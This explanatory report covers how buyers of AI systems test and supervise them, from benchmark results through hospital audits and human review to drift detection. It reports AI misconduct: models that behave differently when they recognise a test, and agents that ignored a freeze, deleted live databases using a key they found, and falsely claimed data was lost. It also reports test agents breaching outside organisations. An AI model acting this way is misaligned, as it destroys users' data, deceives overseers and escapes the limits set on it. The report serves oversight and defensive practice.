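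Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested, even when no one asks. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, while working on a web-research benchmark called BrowseComp, guessed which benchmark it was taking. In one of Anthropic's alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends, its successor Opus 4.7 said it suspected a test in about 9 percent of transcripts. Such counts are a minimum, because they include only the suspicions a model voices. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very low rates in its own tests but warns that models are probably sometimes aware of a test without mentioning it in their reasoning.

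*EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model may behave better in a test because it thinks someone is watching, or worse because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

Researchers still dispute how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested by adjusting its internal workings, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that tests models for deception, trained models to act covertly less often and found that the training also made them more aware of their situation, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites 2026 work by Knecht and colleagues, who inserted or deleted thoughts about being tested in the reasoning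 of open-weight models and found that the models' answers changed little or not at all. A similar experiment in 2025 did change how often models acted covertly. Perhaps awareness matters more when a model has something to hide than when it is answering a question, but these experiments used different models and do not settle the dispute.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Hua and colleagues demonstrated a partial remedy in 2025. They trained a model to behave differently when tested, then altered its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. This requires access to the model's internals, which the buyer of a closed model doesn't have.

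This is probably a minor worry for the benefits office. Its test cases are real enquiries, so they look like live work, and the studies above give little reason to think that a model drafts housing letters better when it suspects a test. An organisation about to give an agent access to its payment system has more reason for concern. It can send test cases through the same account and with the same instructions as live work, and have staff mark a random sample of live output every month. If the live output is clearly worse than the test output, the test was misleading, whatever the reason.

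### What hospitals do

The best evidence on how buyers test models is about US hospitals. Most of it concerns predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. These are easier to test than a chatbot because the hospital can later compare the predictions with which patients fell ill.

In the best-known case, Wong and colleagues independently tested a sepsis model in 2021 from Epic, the leading vendor of electronic health records in the US. *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, an article on evaluating AI in healthcare, reports an AUROC of 0.63, far below the advertised performance. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so random guessing would score 0.5. Hospitals had been using the model widely, and any hospital with enough patient records and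 a competent statistician could have run the same test.

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* reports how Stanford's hospitals compared a model they had bought from Epic with one that Stanford had built. Both identify patients near the end of life. Among general hospital patients, Epic's model identified 20 percent of those whose death within a set time would not have surprised their doctors, and Stanford's identified 69 percent. In the cancer wards, the figures were 27 and 89 percent. When Epic's model did flag someone, the doctors usually agreed. The comparison slightly favors Stanford's model, because it flagged over three times as many patients in both settings. The doctors' expectations are also only a stand-in for actual deaths. Still, the results showed that Epic's model would not suit a hospital that wanted to reach most such patients.

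Few hospitals have Stanford's resources. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analyses a 2024 survey that 2,174 hospitals answered. Among those using predictive models, 65.6 percent had checked most or all of them for accuracy on their own patients' data, 52.9 percent had checked for bias, and 53.3 percent monitored them after installation. Just under half did all three, and almost a third did none of them for most of their models. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* gives lower figures from an earlier survey, 61 percent for accuracy and 44 percent for bias, so local checking may be growing slowly. Only about half of hospitals responded to the 2024 survey, and they assessed their own practices, so the true figures could well be lower.

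The hospitals that test most thoroughly were not the first to buy generative AI, the kind that writes text. In 2024, 31.5 percent of hospitals used it within their records system and another 24.7 percent planned to within a year. Among these hospitals, those that did all three kinds of check were 12 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those that did only one. Those that used their records vendor's predictive models were 22 points more likely to be using it already than those that got such models only elsewhere. Everson and colleagues suggest that adoption depends more on the vendor and on money than on a hospital's ability to test. Their survey cannot prove this, and hospitals that did no checks were also slower to adopt than those that did one. If a third of hospitals don't check models whose predictions they can compare with what happened, hospitals probably check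 software that writes discharge notes even less.

### The Pentagon

The US military has a much longer tradition of testing what it buys. In July 2025 it made awards worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and critics soon accused it of abandoning that tradition.

In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued that proper testing takes much longer than the Pentagon took to make these awards. She added that the Pentagon had recently halved its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees tests of whether new equipment works under realistic conditions. She thought the public test results for the four companies' models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military systems, which require an independent assessment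 of the maker's claims.

The department replied that it would assess "both the opportunities and risks of frontier AI models" while building prototypes, and would manage risk throughout. When the reporter asked what testing was done before the awards, an official declined to add anything.

There is a reasonable case for testing after the award, once the department knows what it will use a model for. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, was happy for staff to experiment. But he complained that the reply did not explicitly mention testing, and he wanted both the companies' own results and government tests before anyone used the models in operations. Khlaaf thought that even experiments could do harm. For example, if the military trains a model further on sensitive data, outsiders may be able to extract some of that data from its answers.

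None of this shows that the department skipped testing. It would not say, and by Anthropic's account it had the opportunity to test. Nor is all of the Pentagon's testing capacity in one office. The Army's Project Linchpin has a contract for test and evaluation services, and Maven runs its own trials. The form of the awards doesn't help outsiders find out, however. GAO describes them as "other transaction agreements", which are mostly exempt from federal purchasing rules and which it has found to carry a risk of less transparency and accountability. (DefenseScoop calls them ordinary contracts with no fixed quantity. GAO, as the auditor, is more likely to be right.)

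Shanahan also wanted to know whether the companies had given the government their models' weights, which would let it examine the models much more closely. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights.

### When the product changes

A buyer's own test results go out of date, just as a system card does. A buyer is most likely to hear about a change when a version is being retired, which forces it to evaluate another model by a deadline. The benefits office could then face another 250 hours of marking, unless it can use somebody else's tests, such as those the US General Services Administration repeats on leading models.

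Other changes come without notice. The vendor may alter the model's instructions, as happened three times in 2025 to Grok, xAI's chatbot, on the social network X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. A model's behaviour can also change because something breaks, or because the host quantises the model (stores its weights less precisely) to save money, at some risk to quality.

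The developer may not notice that a model has got worse either. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that intermittently degraded Claude's answers in 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) points out that the bugs went undetected for weeks, although at the peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic admitted that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting" (quoted on Simon Willison's blog), in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. Buyers generally want such rules, but the rules make it harder for a developer to find faults.

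In spring 2026, users complained for six weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three changes to the software around the model were responsible, and that the weights and the API had not changed. One change was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Instead it did so at every turn for the rest of the session, which made Claude seem forgetful, according to Anthropic's report, quoted in Willison (2026), *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. A customer who had monitored only the model through the API would have found nothing wrong, so buyers need to test the product their staff use.

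### Detecting a change from the outside

Repeating a full evaluation every week to check for changes would be too expensive. The buyer can instead use a two-sample test, which checks whether two batches of answers look as though they came from the same source. The test compares batches because a model's answers to the same question vary, so a single different reply doesn't show that the model has changed.

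Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one for language models. In their main experiments the tester takes 25 prompts and collects about ten answers to each from a reference model, then does the same with the API under suspicion. For any two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which they have the same fragment of text. Let R be the average count for two reference answers, S the average for two answers from the API, and M the average for one of each. The distance between the two sources is

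D = R + S − 2M.

If both sources are the same, the three averages should be about equal and D should be near zero. Suppose R is 12, S is 14 and M is 9. Then D is 8, because answers resemble others in their own batch more than answers in the other batch. To check whether chance could explain a D of 8, the tester can shuffle all the answers into two random piles, recompute D, and repeat this a thousand times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles give a D of 8 or more, the sources probably differ.

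With ten answers per prompt, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77.4 percent of the time at the median. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognise its model's text.) It detected every substitution of a different model, except between some closely related models. Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial endpoints advertised as serving Meta's Llama models. An endpoint is a particular model as sold by a particular host. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published, and some of them differed more than a different model would have. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

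A positive result does not mean the model has got worse. On a programming task, endpoints that were further apart tended to differ more in accuracy, but the link was only moderate. The test is more useful for deciding when to repeat the buyer's own evaluation.

Gao and colleagues could use Meta's weights as their reference because Meta had published them. The buyer of a closed model has no such reference, so it has to compare today's answers with those it collected earlier from the same API. This can show that something has changed since then, but not whether the earlier answers came from the model described in the system card or from a version the host had already compressed.

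Newer methods make the monitoring much cheaper. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months. They recorded the probabilities that each model gave to the most likely first fragments of its reply. These probabilities shift when almost anything in the model changes. They estimate that this would cost 14 cents a year per endpoint at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the test by Gao and colleagues.

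The researchers found 37 suspected changes. All but three were to open-weight models, and none were among OpenAI's 19 endpoints. This is mildly reassuring for buyers who deal directly with a large developer, though xAI's endpoints had one suspected change and Microsoft's Azure cloud had two. When the researchers asked four companies about such changes, two did not answer and two would not give details. The method also works only if the host returns the probabilities, and only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, do so.

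The group's 2026 method doesn't need them. Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts to which a model is almost equally likely to respond with either of two first words. Even at the lowest randomness setting, the model sometimes gives one word and sometimes the other. After even a small change to the weights, it usually gives only one of them, so a few one-word answers a day are enough to detect the change. Over 23 days, they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One host's public changelog confirmed a change in which requests for an old Mistral model were redirected to a newer one twice its size. A customer who didn't read the changelog could have kept requesting the old model without knowing it had been replaced.

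These results may not carry over to the most expensive frontier models. In a wider search, the researchers found suitable prompts at 78 percent of 131 endpoints, but they left out costlier ones. The method failed at two endpoints where the host hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the model's first word.

Monitoring is also harder if the seller is dishonest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could recognise test questions and send only those to the real model, or mix the real model's answers with those of a cheaper one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that substitution was widespread among the unofficial resellers it audited, which attract customers who face regional restrictions or high official prices. Buyers can defend themselves better if they have the model's weights. With *API-TAIL* (2026), for instance, a buyer runs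 the genuine model and measures how likely it would be to produce each of the seller's answers, which can expose a seller that substitutes another model for only some requests.

The benefits office could run the basic routine with one competent programmer. On the day it accepts the system, it saves a few hundred answers from both the API and the product its caseworkers use. A script collects new answers every day and compares the batches. If the office accepts a 1 percent risk of a false alarm each day, it will get three or four false alarms a year. After each alarm, it can grade a modest sample of replies before deciding whether to repeat the whole evaluation. The office has to start collecting before anything goes wrong, because otherwise it will have no earlier answers to compare.

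## What must a buyer's own staff do to run a system safely?

Watching for changes is only one of the jobs that stay with the buyer, however good the model is. A benefits office that buys the best model on sale still decides which letters it drafts, which records it can open and what to do when an applicant complains. Much of the skill these jobs need has little to do with AI:

| Task | Competence it needs | What goes wrong without it |
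|---|---|---|
| Choosing uses | Knowing the work and what a wrong answer costs | Managers extend a system that did well on housing letters to appeals, which nobody tested |
| Setting permissions | Security engineering | An agent deletes or leaks records that its job never required |
| Connecting data | Data engineering, and knowing which records are current | The model applies last year's benefit rates |
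| Keeping logs | Knowing what to record, for how long, and who may read it | Nobody can work out how the system reached a disputed answer |
| Reviewing outputs | Being able to do the task unaided, and having time to | Reviewers approve whatever they see |
| Noticing drift (a change in the system or in the work it receives) | Basic statistics, and answers saved from earlier | Errors rise for months before anyone complains |
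| Stopping the system | Authority to stop it, and staff who can work without it | Staff see a fault but carry on, because the letters have to go out |
| Recovering from errors | Tested backups, and a way to find every affected case | The office fixes the fault but not the letters it has already sent |

One person is unlikely to have all of these skills. It probably takes a caseworker to spot a wrong entitlement and an engineer to restrict an account's access to the case database.

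Even a large buyer can fail to connect a good model to its own records. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic become AI consultants as enterprise customers struggle* describes how Fnac, a French retailer, tested models from OpenAI and Google for customer support. The agents kept mixing up serial numbers, and the system reportedly worked only after another developer, AI21 Labs, helped.

Logs are easy to neglect because they are of little use until something goes wrong. Suppose the office finds out in June that the model has been using an old income limit since the start of March. At 50,000 letters a year, it has sent about 12,500 in that time. If the log shows which rules the model consulted for each letter, an engineer can list the affected letters in an afternoon. If it doesn't, caseworkers have to recheck all 12,500, which takes more than 1,000 hours at five minutes each.

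Stopping the system gets harder the longer it runs well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this now applies to AI agents. They want organisations to rotate the people who oversee agents, train them to notice their own fatigue, and keep up their skill at the underlying work. The benefits office could have each caseworker write a few letters a week from scratch, though this would take up some of the time the system was supposed to save.

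### How much human review catches

Most organisations rely on a person to check the system's output, and European law requires human oversight of high-risk uses. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer, weakens this safeguard. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the machine did not flag.

Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a month and 2 percent of them are wrong, which is 200 errors. If reviewers check every decision and catch 60 percent of the errors, they correct 120 and let 80 through. If they check a random 5 percent instead, they see 500 decisions containing about ten errors, and they catch about six and let the other 194 through.

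At five minutes a decision, checking every decision takes about 830 hours a month, the work of five or six people. Checking the sample of 500 takes about 42 hours. The sample protects hardly any applicants directly, but the office can use it to estimate roughly how often the system is wrong. If reviewers find six errors in the sample, the apparent error rate is 1.2 percent. The office can correct this to the true figure of 2 percent only if it knows that its reviewers miss four errors in ten. Even then, a sample this small is compatible with any rate from about 0.7 to 4.4 percent.

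The sample is better at detecting a large rise in errors. If the error rate doubled, the reviewers would find about 12 errors a month instead of six. An office that investigates whenever they find 11 or more would detect the increase in about two months out of three, and would have a false alarm about once every two years.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. If reviewers who check every decision wrongly overturn 1 percent of the 9,800 correct ones, they create 98 new errors. After 830 hours of work, the month ends with 178 wrong decisions instead of 200.

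A 60 percent catch rate may be too high. The clearest figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. If the reviewers in the example caught only 20 percent of errors, 160 would get through each month.

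The researchers had made up the suggestions, so the experiment measures trust in a supposed AI rather than the effect of a current model. The evidence on language models is thinner but similar. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors who used a state-of-the-art language model showed significant automation bias, even when the model was wrong. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's list of possible diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. Much of the improvement disappeared when the model's answers were biased, and having the model reason further did not restore it.

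*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them ten times as likely to decide correctly (presumably in odds), while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were without advice. It adds that junior staff and non-specialists agree with wrong answers more often. The staff of a buyer without expertise have the most to gain from a good system, but they are also the least likely to notice when it is wrong.

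All of these studies are about medicine, and a caseworker with the rulebook open may do better than a radiologist reading an ambiguous image. But a reviewer may do much worse than 60 percent. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a large machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found a flaw that the researchers had planted in a paper. At that rate, reviewers would catch two or three of the 200 errors.

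### Making review work better

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. An office can reduce that work by making corrections as quick as approvals and showing the relevant rule next to each draft.

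The buyer should also avoid telling reviewers that the system is very reliable unless it has checked. In one experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a system's drafts were wrong 30 percent of the time. Reviewers who knew this did at least one lookup to check the draft in all 40 of their reviews. Reviewers who believed the rate was 3 percent did none in 29 of 40. The reviewers appear to have been language models, so the numbers may not hold for people, but a salesperson's claim of 97 percent accuracy could plausibly have the same effect on a busy caseworker.

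Asking the system to explain itself is a less dependable remedy. According to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely on a system too much, though they help when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the whole task. Having people decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance, but it removes most of the time the system saves, so it suits the 5 percent sample better than all 10,000 decisions.

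The office can measure its catch rate by adding known errors to the reviewers' queue. If reviewers find 30 of 50, the 60 percent in the example is about right. The planted errors have to be as subtle as real ones, or the measured rate will be too high.

Sometimes review isn't worth the effort. *Counting the Bandages* suggests that an office drop review only after it has audited enough cases without an error to support an error rate it can accept, using the arithmetic from the earlier table of clean trials. In the study, one of Anthropic's smaller models got through 140 briefs without an error, which supports an error rate below about 2 percent. An office that stops reviewing on this basis has evidence for its decision, which it would lack if its reviewers had quietly stopped reading.

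### Correcting a model the buyer can't change

A buyer can adjust a system's decisions in bulk, for instance by changing the score at which it flags someone, instead of checking them one by one. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested how much a public college can achieve this way. Colleges buy early-warning systems that predict which new students will fail to finish, so that advisers can contact them. These are predictive models, not frontier models, but the college is in a similar position to a buyer of frontier AI. It sees the scores but can't inspect or retrain the model that produces them.

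The researchers had 168,550 student records from a college in Ontario. They could not experiment on the vendor's model, so they built a stand-in of the same general type and treated it as closed. They applied six published methods for making a model's outputs fairer and measured the results on 42,138 records they had set aside.

Before any correction, the stand-in predicted success for 91.6 percent of international students and 75.6 percent of domestic ones. A prediction of success can disadvantage a student, because it means no call from an adviser. Among students who did not complete their programme on time, the stand-in had wrongly predicted success for 56.3 percent of the international ones and 43.8 percent of the domestic ones.

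Two of the six methods made this gap worse. As the researchers had set them up, both treated the smallest group, here international students, as disadvantaged and changed some of its predictions to "success". One method changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and the share of struggling international students that the system missed rose from 56.3 to 77.3 percent.

A third method almost closed the gap between men and women in how often the system correctly identified students who would succeed, but it did so by predicting success for nearly everyone. The system then missed 83.7 percent of struggling women, up from 56.1 percent, and 73.4 percent of struggling men, up from 40.6 percent. A fourth method evened out the predictions across groups by flagging about half of all students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, that would give each adviser about 100 students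 to contact in the first weeks of term. The remaining two methods did little to reduce the disparities.

McConvey and colleagues call corrections "fairness theatre" when they improve the figures on a dashboard but leave the students who need help no better off. A manager who saw only that the gap between men and women had closed would conclude that the third method had worked.

The researchers were able to partly correct one of the two misdirected methods. When they told it to favour the group with the lower predicted success rate, the gap between domestic and international students fell from 16 points to under nine, but the system then missed 49.9 percent of struggling domestic students, up from 43.8. The same instruction made the other method do nothing. So the college can change which students the system overlooks, but it needs someone who can identify the group being overlooked now and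 who checks the advisers' lists as well as the dashboard. That person must also be able to tell which methods are usable. The researchers had planned to test a seventh, but it could compare only two groups at a time and would have needed months of computing.

The exact figures come from the stand-in, and the vendor's model may make different mistakes. The researchers also chose to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged, which another team might have avoided. But a college without a data scientist could easily make the same choice and would have nobody to run the comparison that exposed it.

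### Agents with more access than anyone could supervise

A caseworker can catch a bad letter before it goes out, but an agent with enough access may do damage before anyone checks. This happened to three customers in 2025 and 2026.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for people who build and sell software, spent nine days building an app by describing what he wanted in ordinary language to an agent from Replit. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and over 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters. The agent then told him, falsely, that the data was gone for good, but he recovered it.

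The model was at fault for ignoring the freeze and for its false claim about recovery, and Replit was at fault for the product's design. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the product used a single database for previews, tests and live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and began to separate the databases. Lemkin had not known that test and live data were stored together, and he believed the agent about the recovery. The Stack (2025) notes that Replit's quick-start guide described the rollback feature, including for databases. It also doubts that a test project a few days old counts as a production system. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge an agent that made such a claim about recovery.

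The second case did more harm to other people. PocketOS sells booking software to car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 a programming agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it ran into a login problem. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for a key to do so and found one in an unrelated file. In nine seconds, one command to the hosting company, Railway, deleted the live database and the backups stored with it. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

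Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and its instructions prohibited destructive actions unless the user requested them, so the model was partly at fault. But Railway carried out deletions immediately when software requested them through its API, while people using its website had 48 hours to cancel. Eleven days earlier, another customer had lost a database through the same API. In a support thread titled *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that this was documented.

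Crane and Railway disagree about whether the key's powers could have been limited. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete data. He says Railway offered no way to limit what a key can do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab replies that narrower keys existed but admits that the process for creating a key didn't make the choice obvious. Both may be right, because the narrower keys he describes mainly limit which projects a key can reach. Either way, PocketOS had left a powerful key where its agent could read it, and its newest separate backup was three months old. Railway restored the data within days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), and extended the 48-hour delay to its software interface.

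In the third case, the operator takes nearly all of the blame. Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which teaches data engineering online. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure from a written description. Terraform keeps a file that lists what it has built, and he had left that file on his old computer. Without it, Terraform started to build everything again, as if nothing existed. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. Then he copied the file over from the old computer.

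In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev explains that he didn't notice the agent unpack the file and start using it. The agent then proposed cleaning up with a single Terraform command that destroys everything on the list. He thought this sounded sensible and let it run. But the list now included the live course platform, so the command deleted the platform, two and a half years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Amazon found a copy that he couldn't see and restored it after 24 hours.

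Claude had advised Grigorev to keep the two projects apart, but he overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent chose a dangerous command without checking what it would destroy, but Grigorev had allowed it to run such commands and had stopped reviewing its plans.

In these cases, an agent tried to delete something because the model made a mistake, and it succeeded because its permissions allowed it. A model usually follows an instruction such as "never delete anything", but a key that cannot delete anything works even when the model ignores its instructions. Crane draws the same conclusion, so an operator can prevent most of the damage without understanding the model. Staff give the agent its own account, which can reach only a copy of the data, and keep powerful keys where the agent can't read them. They also keep a backup under a separate account and practise restoring it.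 Grigorev now has a script that restores his database from the backup every night and checks that it works. These are ordinary habits of system administration, but a buyer without an administrator may never have heard of them.

The agents' own explanations are a poor guide to what went wrong, and a log of their commands is better evidence. Replit's agent wrote that it had panicked, and the one at PocketOS produced what Crane calls a confession. A model writes such an account afterwards, when somebody asks for it, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that agents' accounts of their behaviour can be misleading.

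### Why expertise is not enough

Of the three, Grigorev is the hardest to dismiss as an amateur. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that he knows Terraform well enough to teach it and his courses have reached more than 100,000 people. Fortune (2026) attributed the loss to "a small setup mistake on a new laptop". Expertise helped the radiologists but didn't come close to solving the problem. When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced did more than twice as well as the beginners but still got more than half of the mammograms wrong.

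Experts also get tired. Agents often request permission before they act, and Mitchell and colleagues describe how users who approve many requests in a row stop reading them. Experienced programmers also take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says. A buyer who hires good engineers and has them approve hundreds of requests a day wastes much of their skill.

The developers' own record in 2026 strengthens the objection. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cyber-security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About a week later, OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that it had set up wrongly, some as far back as April. At both companies, the barriers around the agents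 failed, and so did the monitoring that should have caught the breaches quickly. No buyer knows these models better than the companies that built them, and few can pay for comparable security staff. A less skilled operator should expect to make similar mistakes when setting up an agent and to take longer to find them.

One could object that the comparison is unfair to buyers. The developers were testing some of the most capable models on breaking into computers, one of the most dangerous uses, while most buyers want help with letters, summaries and customer questions. If the benefits office's model has no tools and a caseworker sends every letter, the model can't delete a database or attack another organisation. Its worst failure is a wrong letter, which matters a great deal to the applicant but affects only one case unless the same fault is repeated across thousands of letters.

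This reply is right about systems that cannot do much, but it is less convincing about agents, because the jobs in the three customer cases were ordinary too. PocketOS's agent was doing a routine task in a test environment, and it deleted live data because it could reach a key. A narrow purpose gives little protection if the system has wide access. The vendor can also widen that access later by adding a feature, so someone on the buyer's staff has to recheck the permissions after each update.

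## What changes when the vendor or a contractor runs the system for the buyer?

The benefits office could avoid most of these jobs by paying someone else to do them. Typically, forward-deployed engineers from the vendor work inside the buyer's organisation, connect the model to its records and often stay to keep the system running. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, began working this way in the mid-2000s. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's DeployCo subsidiary adopts Palantir's playbook*, its software was nearly unusable without heavy customisation, so it sent engineers to adapt it on site for intelligence agencies and military clients.

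### The operators of 2026

Four companies committed about $9 billion to this kind of work between May and July 2026, according to Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention*. The largest share went to the Deployment Company, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 11 May with more than $4 billion and 19 partners, including investment firms, consultancies and integrators. OpenAI majority-owns and controls it. The company first agreed to buy Tomoro, a consulting firm with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists. Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* reports that a second purchase brought the number of these staff into the hundreds.

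A week before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and three investment firms announced a $1.5 billion venture for mid-sized companies. It opened in July as Ode, with a core staff from Fractional AI, a services firm acquired in May, and engineers from Anthropic (2026).

Amazon followed on 30 June with $1 billion for a unit that assigns each pod of five or six people to a single customer, according to The Next Web (2026). Reports of Microsoft's programme disagree. TechRadar's *Who really needs Forward Deployed Engineers around AI?*, an opinion piece by a software company's marketing chief, cites CNBC for a figure of $3.5 billion and a plan to hire 6,000 people. Microsoft announced $2.5 billion and said it was "embedding 6,000 industry and engineering experts at customers". It is unclear from this wording how many of them already worked there.

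Barron's, a financial magazine, estimated in mid-November 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 800 forward-deployed engineers, most of them recruited in the past year. Neither company publishes a number. According to Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*, Barron's based its estimate on scraped LinkedIn data and the two companies' purchases of firms that employ such engineers. The count is rough because it depends on how people describe their own jobs. But even if it is off by half, most buyers will never see one of these engineers. In teams of five or six, 800 people could serve about 150 customers at a time, and OpenAI alone says that more than a million businesses have adopted its products.

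Other buyers will probably get a consultant or an integrator. Lightcast found about 7,300 US job advertisements for forward-deployed engineers in the first nine months of 2026, up from 1,200 in all of 2025, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of specialized engineers deployed by AWS, Anthropic*. Three of the four biggest advertisers were the consultancies Deloitte, Accenture and KPMG.

Many of these consultants have ties to a developer. Anthropic is spending $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027, starting with staff from Accenture, Bain, Deloitte and McKinsey, and OpenAI wants to certify 300,000 consultants by the end of 2026. Bain, Capgemini and McKinsey have also invested in OpenAI's Deployment Company, so they stand to profit when they advise a buyer to choose OpenAI. The Deployment Company's partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses, which OpenAI hopes to win as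 customers. Managers at these businesses may find it awkward to turn down an operator that their owner has invested in.

### One engagement from start to finish

Suppose the benefits office hires such a team. In the typical engagement OpenAI describes, the engineers first assess where AI could create the most value, then choose a few workflows with the customer's managers. The office therefore helps choose from a list that the engineers draw up. An experienced engineer might steer the office away from appeals, where a wrong answer does more harm, and that advice could be worth the whole fee. But the same engineer is less likely to suggest that a clearer form on the office's website would help applicants more than any model.

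When a vendor or contractor runs the system, its engineers design, build, test and deploy it. Unless the office brings its own test cases, those engineers also decide what counts as a good answer. Even an honest team can overestimate the system's accuracy. Suppose it tries 20 versions of the model's instructions on the same 300 letters, and each version's true accuracy is 90 percent. If the versions make unrelated mistakes, the best will score about 93 percent by luck, and the team will pick that version and report that score. The office can easily correct this by holding back a few hundred letters from the engineers and testing the chosen version on them.

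The engineers need passwords and keys to the office's systems, and the four companies' announcements don't settle who should hold them. Amazon comes closest to settling this, because it builds the system inside the customer's own cloud account, where the customer can in principle shut the engineers out. But somebody at the office has to know which keys exist. If an engineer created a key for an agent, that key still works after the engineer's account is closed at the end of the contract. PocketOS lost its database because of one overlooked key.

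The contract determines who judges success, and operators increasingly want to be paid for results. Amazon charges fixed prices based on outcomes, according to Constellation Research's *AWS launches forward deployed engineering unit with $1 billion investment* (2026). Ode is also pushing to be paid this way, though The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reports that such ventures are still working out how to charge. Forrester argues that outcome-based pricing moves risk from the buyer to the provider, which is true if the buyer can measure the result it cares about.

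Suppose the office pays the operator one dollar for each letter that goes out without a caseworker changing it. The office sends 50,000 letters a year and caseworkers change 20 percent of them, so the operator earns $40,000. The team then redesigns the screen so that a change takes a few more clicks and, like the people in the labelling experiment, caseworkers make fewer changes. If they change only 10 percent, the operator earns another $5,000, and 5,000 letters that a caseworker would have corrected go out as they are. This could happen without anyone intending it, and the office would notice only if it kept marking a random sample of letters itself.

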